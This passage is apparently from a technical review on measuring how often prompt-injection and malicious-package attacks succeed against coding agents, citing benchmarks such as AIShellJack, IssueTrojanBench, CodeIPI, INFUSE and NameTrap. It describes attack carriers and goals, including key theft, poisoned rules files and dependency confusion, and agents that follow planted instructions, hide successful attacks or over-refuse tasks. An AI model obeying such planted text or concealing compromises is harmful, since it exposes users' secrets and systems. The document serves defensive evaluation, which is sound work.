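where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 successes in 200 attempts, this gives 14 per cent for an attacker with 10 attempts. Averaging over all scenarios gives the rate for the whole test. The method suits attackers who repeat themselves better than attackers who learn, since picking attempts at random ignores their order.

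To predict the success rate for more attempts than anyone has made, researchers need a model of how the chance of success varies between scenarios. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that this chance varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to a small number of attempts per request, then use it to predict the rate for a large number. In their jailbreak tests, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate for 1,000 attempts, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

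Their approach allows requests to differ in difficulty but still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed, because a beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero. That may be wrong for coding agents if attacks can never succeed in some scenarios.

Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. A comparison at one number of attempts may therefore not hold for an attacker who makes more or fewer.

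Some attackers need an attack to work consistently more than they need repeated tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt on a given request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k, which falls as k grows, while the chance of at least one success rises. For an attack that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97 per cent, but the chance of five successes is only 3 per cent. A report that gives a rate "over five attempts" has to specify which of these two measures it uses.

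### What to measure alongside attack success

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, because it never follows a planted instruction, but it is useless. The measures below identify such agents and also distinguish between agents that resist attacks in different ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for an agent that refuses every task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Successful attacks ÷ attacked runs | 0% |
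| Task completion under attack | Attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task ÷ attacked runs | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | Clean runs in which the agent refuses or warns ÷ clean runs | 100% |
| Alert rate | Attacked runs in which the agent warns the user about the suspicious material ÷ attacked runs | Up to 100%, depending on what it tells the user |
| Concealment rate | Successful attacks that the agent does not mention to the user ÷ successful attacks | Undefined |

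Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a public benchmark of bug-fixing tasks, reports both injection resistance and task completion. It has 35 samples with planted instructions and 10 clean ones. In its published results, which cover models that have since been superseded, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each resisted 85.7 per cent of injections. But GPT-4o completed 73.3 per cent of all tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 44.4 per cent, so the smaller model may have resisted some injections only because it got less done.

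Combining the measures into one score can also hide how often an agent follows injected instructions. The benchmark's accuracy score requires the agent both to resist the injection and to finish the task, so an agent that always refuses gets zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.6 per cent and GPT-4o scored 62.2, even though Sonnet 4 followed 11 of the 35 planted instructions and GPT-4o only 5. Sonnet 4 made up the difference by completing every task. Somebody choosing an agent for security would want to see the injection and task-completion rates separately.

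**False alarms.** Attacks are rare in ordinary work, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than real ones. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 issues a year contain a planted instruction. An agent that warns about all 10 and wrongly warns about 1 per cent of the clean issues will produce about 100 false warnings alongside the 10 real ones, and its user may soon stop reading them. None of the models refused a clean task in the *CodeIPI* results, but 10 clean samples are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

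**Alerts.** An agent can resist an injection without alerting anyone. GPT-4.1 resisted 97.1 per cent of the injections in *CodeIPI* and never mentioned one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to flag any, and it flagged one of 35. If the agent doesn't report the injection, the planted text stays in the repository, where a colleague's agent may read it next. Testers should also record when the warning comes, since one that arrives after the agent has sent a key reports the leak without preventing it.

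A user is less likely to notice an attack if the agent also completes the requested work. Ning and colleagues counted runs in which both the attack and the user's task succeeded. For attacks confined to a single session, this happened in 30.1 per cent of runs, averaged over six agents. When such an attack succeeded, the user's task also succeeded in 48.1 per cent of runs. These figures measure concealment only indirectly, because an agent can finish the task and still report something odd in its final message. A direct measure would check that message.

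Caution can also reduce useful work. In the same study, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code refused attacks more often than the other agents, and its task success fell from 61.4 per cent with clean skills to 47.6 per cent with poisoned ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that it sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the harmful ones.

**Severity.** An attack success rate gives the same weight to adding a misleading comment as to stealing a production key. *CodeIPI* assigns its attacks to three severity tiers, which testers can run separately. Weighting successes by severity would give a single score, but the weights depend on what the agent can access. Reporting a separate rate for each harmful goal lets readers apply their own weights.

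### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every rate depends on a judge, which may be a program, a model or a person. Automated judges make characteristic errors in both directions.

| Kind of judge | What it examines | Likely false success | Likely missed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | Files, permissions or network records after the run | The user's task required the same change | The agent reached the goal by a route the check does not cover |
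| Harmless marker | A unique string in a planted command or a dummy secret | The agent quoted or searched for the string | The agent reworded the command or encoded the secret |
| Model judge | The record of the run | The agent discussed the attack, or claimed an action it never took | The harmful step looked routine in a long record |

Programmatic checks are the easiest to repeat, and Anthropic used one to verify successes in its browser test. It does not specify what kind of judge it used in its coding test. Ning and colleagues wrote a separate check for each attack and discarded cases where the check could wrongly report success. *CodeIPI* checks for persistence more broadly. It compares file fingerprints before and after the run and flags new or modified infrastructure files, including the list of required packages. A legitimate bug fix could also change that list, so a tester should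 run the same task without the planted instruction to see whether the check still flags a change.

*CodeIPI* uses markers to detect attacks without letting them do damage. Each planted command contains a unique string, and the scorer looks for that string in the agent's tool calls. The network is off, so the agent cannot send dummy secrets anywhere. Instead, the scorer counts a leak if a secret appears in tool output or in the agent's text. This catches attempted theft, but it could also flag an agent that printed its environment settings while looking for a bug.

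Scoring programs can have bugs. Inspect Evals changed the leak scorer on 14 April 2026 so that it checks the results of tool calls. The published figures date from 9 April, before the fix, so they may undercount leaks.

Model judges can detect forms of success that nobody anticipated. Their overall results can also be close to a rule-based judge's even when the results for particular attacks differ. Ying and colleagues' two judges differed by only 0.3 percentage points on full success overall. For attacks that disguised their wording, however, the rule-based judge counted 13.6 per cent of text-based runs as successful, and the model judge counted 9.1 per cent. The model judge's figure was higher for some other methods, so the differences partly cancelled out. Model judges also read the planted instruction as part of the record, so it might mislead them as well as the agent.

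A model judge's decisions need to be checked against those of human reviewers. Ning and colleagues used a model to judge whether an agent had used the poisoned file and whether it had refused the attack. They measured its agreement with human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.91 for use of the file and 0.96 for refusal.

Cruder judges, such as a search for refusal phrases, can greatly overstate the success rate. In a jailbreak test, Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks by searching the answers for refusal phrases and by asking a model to grade them. For attacks that translated the request into a less common language, the success rate was 96.0 per cent by the keyword search and 2.7 per cent by the model's grading. When the researchers read 50 of the answers, 31 merely translated the request back into English. A keyword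 search would also wrongly count an attack as successful if an agent wandered off the task without refusing.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors on the attempt-level rate:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge calls successes)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it reports a success rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each agent, especially if one agent tends to quote suspicious text and another ignores it.

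False successes distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent and the judge wrongly reports success in 1 per cent of failed attempts, the measured rate will be about 1.5 per cent, three times too high. Repeated attempts make the scenario-level rate even more sensitive to these errors, because a single false success is enough to mark a scenario as broken. With 200 attempts per scenario, a judge that wrongly reported success in 0.2 per cent of attempts would mark about 13 of 40 scenarios as broken even if no attack had worked.

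At rates this low, a tester can read every recorded success, which would be about 45 transcripts in a test like Anthropic's coding test. Finding the successes that the judge missed takes more work, because they are scattered among thousands of apparent failures. The tester can read a random sample of those failures, plus the runs in which the agent opened the planted file and then did something the user had not asked for.

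## Testing agents with poisoned repositories and issues

A tester gives a coding agent an ordinary programming task in a project that contains an attack, then checks what the agent did. Two benchmarks from 2024 ran similar tests on simpler agents. InjecAgent put the attacker's text into the output of a simulated tool and tested a single step. AgentDojo let the agent work through several steps, using purpose-built tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFUSE* that neither benchmark recreates the conditions of a coding agent, which has a shell that can do almost anything and comes across planted text in the middle of a long job.

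### Building the test

The tester needs a real project and a task that its developers might set. In *Trojan Horse* (2026), each test case is a working copy of an open-source project with its tests and documentation. The task comes from the project's issues and commit history and never mentions the planted material. *AgentBouncer* (2026) takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that the agent does not see. Those tests check whether the agent fixed the issue, regardless of what else it did.

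*AgentBouncer* drew its harmful goals from RedCode-Exec, an earlier collection with 25 categories of risky action. Some categories were only minor steps in an attack, and others did not attack the system at all, so the researchers adapted what they could and dropped eight. They used five variations on each of the remaining 17, for a total of 85 goals, and combined each goal with four ways of reaching the agent to produce 340 attacks.

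Real attacks are a useful check on which attacker goals a test should include. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) classifies 43 attacks hidden in text on GitHub. In 44 per cent of them, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. In 37 per cent, the attacker wanted the agent to do a side job, such as starring and following accounts. In the other 19 per cent, the attacker wanted to falsify the agent's verdict, for instance when it sorts incoming issues. An agent can give a false verdict without running a harmful command, so a test that looks only for harmful commands would miss about a fifth of these attacks.

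The poisoned content has to be somewhere the attacker in the threat model could write. For an attacker who can only post issues, that means the issue, its comments and anything it links to. The task also has to lead the agent to that content.

The agent under test should be the actual product. The tester records its version, model and permission settings, runs it in a container or virtual machine, and deletes that environment after every run, because a settings file that the agent changed in one run could affect the next. *AgentBouncer* used isolated containers with decoy files, and servers controlled by the researchers in place of an attacker's. *RepoGuardBench* goes further by using goals that do no damage even if the agent achieves them.

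An agent that reaches a time or spending limit before it reads the planted text falsely appears to have resisted the attack. *AgentBouncer* set limits of 40 steps and two dollars.

During the run, the tester records every command with its arguments, every file change, every attempted network connection and the agent's final message. The tester also repeats each task without the attack, as a control. This shows whether the agent can do the task, whether it raises false alarms, and how often it takes the action counted as harmful even when there is no attack.

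Some of the clean runs should contain harmless instructions for agents, because real projects have them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* counts 345 hidden texts on GitHub as defensive. More than half were instructions for agents to stay out of a section meant for humans, and about a third were requests for agents to identify themselves. An agent that treated all hidden text as hostile would score well against attacks but ignore these projects' legitimate requests.

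### Poisoned rules files in 2025 products

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025) tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 with AIShellJack, a system that automates attacks through rules files. They took five rules files from a popular public collection and paired each with a matching open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code. They wrote 314 harmful instructions based on Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of commands that security teams use to test their defences. Where a description gave away a hostile purpose, they reworded it in neutral technical language.

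In each run, AIShellJack opened a project with a poisoned rules file, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and let it work for up to three minutes. Both products could run any command without approval. AIShellJack tested all 314 instructions once on each of the five projects with Cursor choosing its own model, and once on the TypeScript project in each of four other configurations, for a total of 2,826 runs.

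With Cursor choosing the model, attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of runs, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, the rates for the five configurations were:

| Product | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

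Claude did better than Gemini in Cursor and worse in Copilot, so even this small table does not rank the two models.

A program judged success by comparing the agent's commands with the intended one. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the intended command's parts matched, or if a single part matched that was not routine setup. Two researchers reviewed 339 runs by hand and found that the program had been right 99.1 per cent of the time. They also found that 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action. If that share applies to the highest result, 84 per cent, the rate of completed attacks was about 75 per cent.

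It is harder to tell why an agent ran a command. Attacks that gather information about the machine had an average success rate of 91.1 per cent, but agents also gather such information in ordinary work. In the TypeScript project, Cursor ran the file-search command `find` 35 times, although the attacks called for it only eight times. Running the same tasks without the attacks would show how many of the apparent successes would have happened anyway. Ordinary work rarely involves sending data to a stranger's server, and attacks of that kind succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time, though this average comes from only nine instructions.

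These results describe products from 2025. A 2026 article by Liu and colleagues repeats the range of 41 to 84 per cent, but it also lists a flaw in Cursor versions before 2.3, so Cursor had changed a good deal since version 1.2.2.

### Malicious issues and the two headline figures

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop handled malicious issues. The models used were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

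*IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's site, describes a test built from six genuine issues in two Python projects, SymPy and requests. The four kinds of attack told the agent to install a disguised package, weaken its own security settings, create a hidden script that contacts the attacker, or overload the machine with processes. The instruction was in the issue, a comment, a PDF, a website, a source file or the alternative text of an image. Further changes to position, language and formatting brought the total to 696 variants. Each variant ran in six combinations of product and model, for 4,176 runs.

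Secondary accounts give the main result as either 66.5 or 79 per cent. The lower figure covers all the runs. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports 2,776 unsafe actions in 4,176 runs, and Singh and colleagues' abstract also gives 66.5 per cent. The higher figure comes from the title of another post on Vaughan's site, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), dated 4 September. The table in that post gives 79.2 per cent as the rate for Codex Desktop alone.

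Even for Codex Desktop, 79.2 per cent mostly reflects the choice of models. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a post of 27 August on the same site, breaks the results down by product and model. GPT-5.3 Codex had a success rate of 84.8 per cent in both Codex Desktop and Cursor, and Sonnet 4.6 had 41.1 per cent in both Cursor and Claude Code. The post gives 73.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 in Codex Desktop and lists no sixth combination. If the sixth was GPT-5.4 in Cursor with the same 73.6 per cent, all the published averages follow:

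| Product | Models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Desktop | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 | 79.2% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.5% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% |

The three rates also fit the total, since they correspond to 590, 512 and 286 successes out of 696, and twice their sum is 2,776. On this reading, each model behaved the same in every product, and Codex Desktop came last only because it ran no Claude model.

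The post of 4 September lists the models differently, with two in each product, including GPT-5.4 in Claude Code. This list and the post's product averages cannot both be right, because two models per product would weight the three products equally and give an overall average of 62.3 per cent.

The attack success rate was 96.6 per cent for installing packages, 84.7 per cent for weakening security settings, 59.8 per cent for hidden scripts and 24.9 per cent for overloading the machine. Sonnet 4.6 blocked every hidden-script and overloading attack, but it installed the package in 83.3 per cent of runs and weakened its security settings in 69.4 per cent.

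The carrier made almost no difference, except for the alternative text of images, where 16.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Vaughan's post of 27 August attributes this exception to agents treating the text as untrusted, while his post of 4 September attributes it to software that often removes the text before it reaches the model. Only the first explanation would count as resistance, because in the second the model would never have seen the attack.

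According to the same posts, all 1,400 rejections came from the models rather than the products' protections. How much this shows depends on when an attack counted as successful. If it counted once the agent ran an installation command, a sandbox that then blocked the download would not be counted as preventing harm.

### Many models in one simple harness

CodeIPI and INFUSE test models in a basic harness instead of a commercial product. This makes the models easier to compare, but the rates do not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

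CodeIPI, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals collection, plants 35 instructions in issues, code comments, READMEs and configuration files. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 15 instructions in READMEs and configuration files but only 9 of the 20 in issues and comments. Inspect Evals suggests that agents find instructions close to the task harder to resist because they have to read that material carefully. The samples are small, however, and Sonnet 4.6 resisted between 80 and 90 per cent of instructions in every type of location. The published runs also included a prompt to protect the model against injections, but testers can switch this prompt off.

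INFUSE is much larger. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues combined 40 tasks, ranging from debugging to deploying software, with 56 attacks. They placed the attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and ran each one only on tasks with a suitable place for it. They tested 19 models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model run one shell command per turn. They completed 720 clean runs and 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of which had no added defences.

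Without added defences, attacks succeeded at an average rate of 19.6 per cent when scored by a model judge and 15.4 per cent when scored by rule-based checks. The judge-scored rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. But Sonnet's low rate comes from runs that a cost limit cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. Sonnet's rate under the rule-based checks was 11.4 per cent.

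The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa 0.53) and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models agreed with the reviewers much more closely (kappa 0.92). For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate was 12.6 per cent by the judge's verdicts and 19.6 per cent by the rule-based checks, a large enough gap to change how the model compares with others.

Some models resisted attacks but completed fewer of their tasks than in clean runs. Attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4 per cent of runs, but its task completion fell from 75.0 per cent in clean runs to 52.6 per cent under attack. GPT-5 completed 94.3 per cent of its tasks under attack, slightly more than in clean runs, but 26.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. It often treated the planted instructions as a requirement of the task and carried them out along with the user's request.

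To see whether the attacks also worked in products, the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex with the same model. Of these, 102 (22.4 per cent) succeeded again. The products may have prevented many of the others, but chance also plays a part, because an attack that works half the time will often fail on a second try in the same harness. Replaying the same attacks in mini-SWE-agent would separate the two effects.

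### When the harm is in the code

An agent can also do harm by writing insecure code, without running any suspicious commands. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names of variables, functions and parameters in Python files. The new names implied, for example, that data was already safe to use. Although the files contained no instructions or vulnerable code, agents were more likely to introduce a particular weakness when adding to them.

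The researchers took 200 files from 31 popular projects and removed the lines in which security scanners had found a weakness. They asked agents to fill in the missing code ten times and kept only the files in which the weakness never reappeared. They then renamed the identifiers, asked agents to complete the files again, and checked the results with two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep. With the same Qwen model in six agents, the attack succeeded in 22.5 to 56.0 per cent of runs. Aider had the highest rate, while Claude Code's was 25.0 per cent and Codex's was 23.8 per cent.

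The evidence of this kind of attack is in the finished code, with no planted command or marker for a scorer to find. The scanners recognise only certain patterns and need code they can analyse. With the small model Nemotron 3 Nano in Codex, they found the weakness in 11.0 per cent of all runs but in 55.0 per cent of the runs they could analyse. Broken output is counted as safe in the first figure and excluded from the second.

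A project's own tests are not enough either. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* studies patches that pass every test but contain a vulnerability. In one of its attacks, GPT-5 mini in the agent OpenHands produced code that exposed private information in 40.7 per cent of cases. A benchmark that measured only task completion would have counted those patches as successes.

The clean baseline matters more here than for other attacks, because agents write insecure code even when nobody is attacking them. The baseline in *NameTrap* is zero only because of the screening. A file with a 5 per cent chance of producing the weakness would pass ten clean runs about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so some of the remaining files may still produce it without an attack.

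Chang and colleagues also tested files with neutral and random names, which provide a better comparison. On average across the six agents, the weakness appeared in 6.6 per cent of runs with neutral names, 11.8 per cent with random names and 31.1 per cent with the attacker's names. The attacker's choice of names added about 19 to 25 percentage points.

The 31.1 per cent applies only to files that had already worked once. The researchers kept a renamed file only if it produced the weakness in a trial, and the trial normally used the same agent and model as the final test. An attacker could also test files this way first, but would have to guess which agent the victim uses or rely on the file working on other agents.

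A successful attack in *NameTrap* also does no damage until someone runs the vulnerable code and an attacker exploits it, so a combined score should not give it the same weight as a stolen key.

### Why the rates differ so much

Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between benchmarks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 41.1 per cent of runs in IssueTrojanBench, 11.4 per cent in CodeIPI and, by the judge's count, 3.2 per cent in INFUSE. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 73.6 per cent in IssueTrojanBench and 12.6 per cent in INFUSE.

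| Benchmark | Agents | Carrier | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | Two products from 2025 | Rules files | The agent runs a command that matches the intended one | 41–84% by configuration |
| IssueTrojanBench | Three products with three models | Issues and linked material | The agent takes the unsafe action | 41–85% by model |
| CodeIPI | Five models in a basic harness | Issues, comments, READMEs, configuration files | A marker, leaked secret or file change appears | 3–31% by model |
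| INFUSE | 19 models in mini-SWE-agent | Files, file names, terminal output, archives | A model judge finds that the injection affected the agent's actions | 3–42% by model |
| NameTrap | Six agents with one model | Names in source code | A scanner finds the targeted weakness | 23–56% by agent |

An attack's success may depend on where the injected text appears and what the user asks the agent to do. AIShellJack placed its attacks in rules files, which exist to tell the agent how to work. Text in an archive or in a program's output has no such authority. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues varied the user's request, and between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded each time, even when the request did not mention the rules. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), however, attacks through test files succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 in 51.3 per cent of runs when the user asked it to run the tests,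 but in only 5.0 per cent when the user asked it to fix a bug.

**Choice of attacks.** Liu and colleagues also varied how they presented the harmful instruction. With some versions, 17 or 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. With two versions that gave the agent less reason to act, none and one succeeded. A benchmark with weak wording could therefore make the same products look almost immune. The selection of attacks also affects the results in INFUSE, which tested defences using 20 attacks on the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. Without defences, the success rate on that subset was 58.2 per cent, three times the average for the whole benchmark.

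Measured rates depend on the model version and the test settings. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 31.4 per cent of the instructions in CodeIPI, and Sonnet 4.6 followed 11.4 per cent. Products also change quickly. According to one of Vaughan's posts, OpenAI planned to withdraw GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August 2026, less than six weeks after Singh and colleagues published their results. AIShellJack's rates apply only to users who let the agent run every command without approval. CodeIPI's rates would probably be higher without its protective prompt, since explicit warnings about injection in INFUSE reduced attack success on the vulnerable subset from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent.

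AIShellJack counts a partly completed command as a success, while INFUSE's rule-based checks test for results such as a changed credential or a stolen file. Even within INFUSE, using the judge instead of these checks changes the average by about four points.

Any two benchmarks differ in several of these conditions at once, so a tester cannot attribute the difference between their rates to any one condition. To measure the effect of the carrier, for example, the tester has to move the same instruction to a different place and keep everything else fixed.

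### Few projects, similar attacks and public tests

The test cases vary little, despite the large numbers of runs. IssueTrojanBench has six original issues, four kinds of attack and six carriers, which give at most 144 combinations. The rest of its 696 variants differ in wording or presentation, and Vaughan's posts report that translation, capital letters and font size had no effect. Every carrier except image text had the same success rate, 72.2 per cent. The variants show that superficial changes make no difference, but they provide little evidence about other issues or projects. Promptfoo likewise cautions that the 66.5 per cent figure does not represent real-world issues or support a ranking of vendors.

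AIShellJack has a wider range of goals, but it wraps all 314 instructions in one template. The small test of wording shows the danger that a model trained to reject that template might resist nearly all the attacks but still fall to ones with the same goals and different wording. AIShellJack's five projects are also too few to show how much the rate varies between projects, and the rate varied by 17 percentage points even among those five.

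Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check it, but it also gives developers the attacks. Developers may deliberately train a model to resist those attacks, or the text may end up in the training data by accident. A better score can then mean that the model has learned to recognise the benchmark's attacks. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning, models resisted familiar attacks but not new ones, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

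Comparing a model's date with a benchmark's can help rule out part of this explanation. In CodeIPI, GPT-4.1 followed one planted instruction and GPT-4o followed five. The tested version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, a year before Inspect Evals published the results, so it probably wasn't trained on the benchmark itself. It may have been trained on similar attacks, since CodeIPI's instructions are either plain commands or commands that claim some authority.

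A tester can keep part of the benchmark private and compare the agent's results on the two parts. The private part should contain different projects and kinds of attack, since reworded copies of the public ones would share their weaknesses. If the agent does much better on the public part and the two parts were equally difficult for older models, it has probably learned the public tests. Publishing results for each project would also let readers see whether an average depends on one or two projects.

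## Testing whether agents install malicious packages

Most attacks in poisoned repositories and issues contain an instruction that the model could recognise and refuse. A malicious package doesn't need one, because the harm comes from its code, which the agent usually doesn't read before installing the package. An agent can do well against planted instructions and still install malware, so packages need separate tests.

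### From a name to running code

A package attack on a coding agent succeeds only if five things happen in turn. Researchers have measured them in separate studies:

1. **The agent proposes a name.** Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had five models write code. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of their references to packages pointed to one that did not exist.
2. **The name resolves to a package.** About 1 per cent of the names those models invented became real packages within six months.
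3. **The agent's check misses the problem.** Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave agents names that differed from the real ones mainly in a hyphen or dot. The agents missed between none and 93 per cent of them, depending on the product and model.
4. **The agent installs the package.** In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, three agents had executed-installation rates of 28 to 43 per cent under a skill that steered them towards invented names.
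5. **The package's code runs.** Of 16,272 known malicious packages in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), 15,583 (96 per cent) activate on installation or download.

These rates come from different agents and tasks, so multiplying them would not give the risk for any real agent. To be multiplied, each rate has to be measured only on the runs that got past the previous step, as with the stages of a prompt injection.

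Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent gets the name wrong in 4 per cent of its package choices and that 1 per cent of the wrong names lead to an attacker's package. The agent's checks miss half of those packages, it installs 90 per cent of the ones it missed, and the code runs in 95 per cent of installations:

0.04 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00017

That is about 17 compromises per 100,000 package choices. If the attacker instead registers a package and writes its name into a project's README, the agent always starts with the wrong name, and that name always resolves. The first two factors are then both 1, so the rate rises to 43 per cent even though the agent is no less careful.

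Many tasks never involve a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3 per cent of 26,760 pull requests. But setting up a freshly cloned project nearly always requires installing packages.

### Altered setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf tested that situation in June 2026. They asked agents to read a cloned project's files, install its dependencies and check that the main module loaded. The request contained no security advice. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker had changed only ordinary project material, such as the README, the list of packages or a build file.

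The researchers tested nine combinations of harness and model. An agent caught an attack if it avoided the bad package or flagged it before installing anything. A warning after installation counted as a failure, because malicious code would already have run. For seven of the tests, the table shows the number of runs in which each combination caught the attack.

| Harness and model | Hyphen or dot changed (of 30) | Misspelling with a pretext (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Untrusted local registry (of 10) | Untrusted external registry (of 10) | Registry hidden in package list (of 10) | Vulnerable version (of 30) |
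|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
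| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination caught at least 29 of 30 obvious misspellings of package names in a README and every misspelling in a manifest file. Changed hyphens and dots were harder to spot. Agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 (8.4 per cent) of the 1,080 runs with a wrong name.

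In 68 of those 91 runs the agent corrected or flagged the name afterwards, but the test may have made this too easy. Nobody had registered the names, so the installations were bound to fail, which is a strong hint that something is wrong. Bagmar and Saraf make this point about a similar test in Rust, where two models noticed a misspelling only because the build failed. It applies to their Python tests too. An agent that looked up a name before installing it would also have found nothing, so agents may catch a smaller share of names that an attacker has registered.

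An installation command can name an extra registry, which companies often use for private packages. In the dependency confusion test, the project needed a package from such a registry. The registry also offered a fake copy of a popular public tool, and the installer chose it over the real one because the fake had a very high version number.

Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents miss attacks on the source "almost everywhere". The results for two of the attacks fit that conclusion: over all nine combinations, agents caught the local registry in 19 per cent of runs and the hidden registry in 28 per cent. Dependency confusion fits less well, because agents caught it in 61 per cent of runs and only Codex and Cursor missed it. Three combinations caught the external registry in every run, and the other six never caught it.

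**Error messages.** Every agent refused to install a package that an error message recommended but neither the README nor the manifest mentioned. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, however, Claude Code followed an error message that gave what looked like the project's own setup command.

According to Bagmar and Saraf, concurrent work by Qu and colleagues (2026) on attacks through skills found that explicit malicious instructions never succeeded under strong defences, but the same payload hidden in documentation succeeded in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases. Both studies suggest that agents are less likely to reject malicious material when it looks like a normal part of the project.

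### What separated the agents that caught the attacks

Opus 4.8 often caught the untrusted registry because it read the package before installing it. It downloaded and unpacked the file and found code that searched the machine's settings for keys and sent them elsewhere. In a failed run, Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that setup was complete.

An agent can read the files and still install the malicious package. In another scenario, a build file redirected the installer to the attacker's registry. Haiku 4.5 often quoted the redirect but treated it as harmless company infrastructure, and it installed the package in all 10 runs. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code noticed the implausibly high version number, worked out what would happen and refused to install the package.

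*PYPILINE* (Pang and colleagues, 2026), the other concurrent study that Bagmar and Saraf name, uses an agent to inspect packages for signs of malicious code. Bagmar and Saraf point out that this cannot help when the package contains no such code, for example when the attacker has only pinned a vulnerable version of a legitimate package.

The harness made a large difference too. In a longer test of the local registry, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI, compared with 10 of 10 in Claude Code. With the external registry, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 10 attacks in Copilot CLI and none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's approval step for the Opus result and Copilot's security-minded system prompt for the Sonnet result. But they ran Claude Code non-interactively, with nobody there to approve commands. They also swapped whole harnesses without testing either feature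 alone, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the harness made the difference.

Several results suggest that the models could recognise the attacks but did not look for them. Sonnet installed the package from the local registry in 10 of 10 runs, then identified the problem every time the user asked for a security review. In Codex, a prompt to verify package sources raised detection of the hidden registry from 0 to 93 per cent. The prompt did not mention vulnerable versions and had no effect on their detection.

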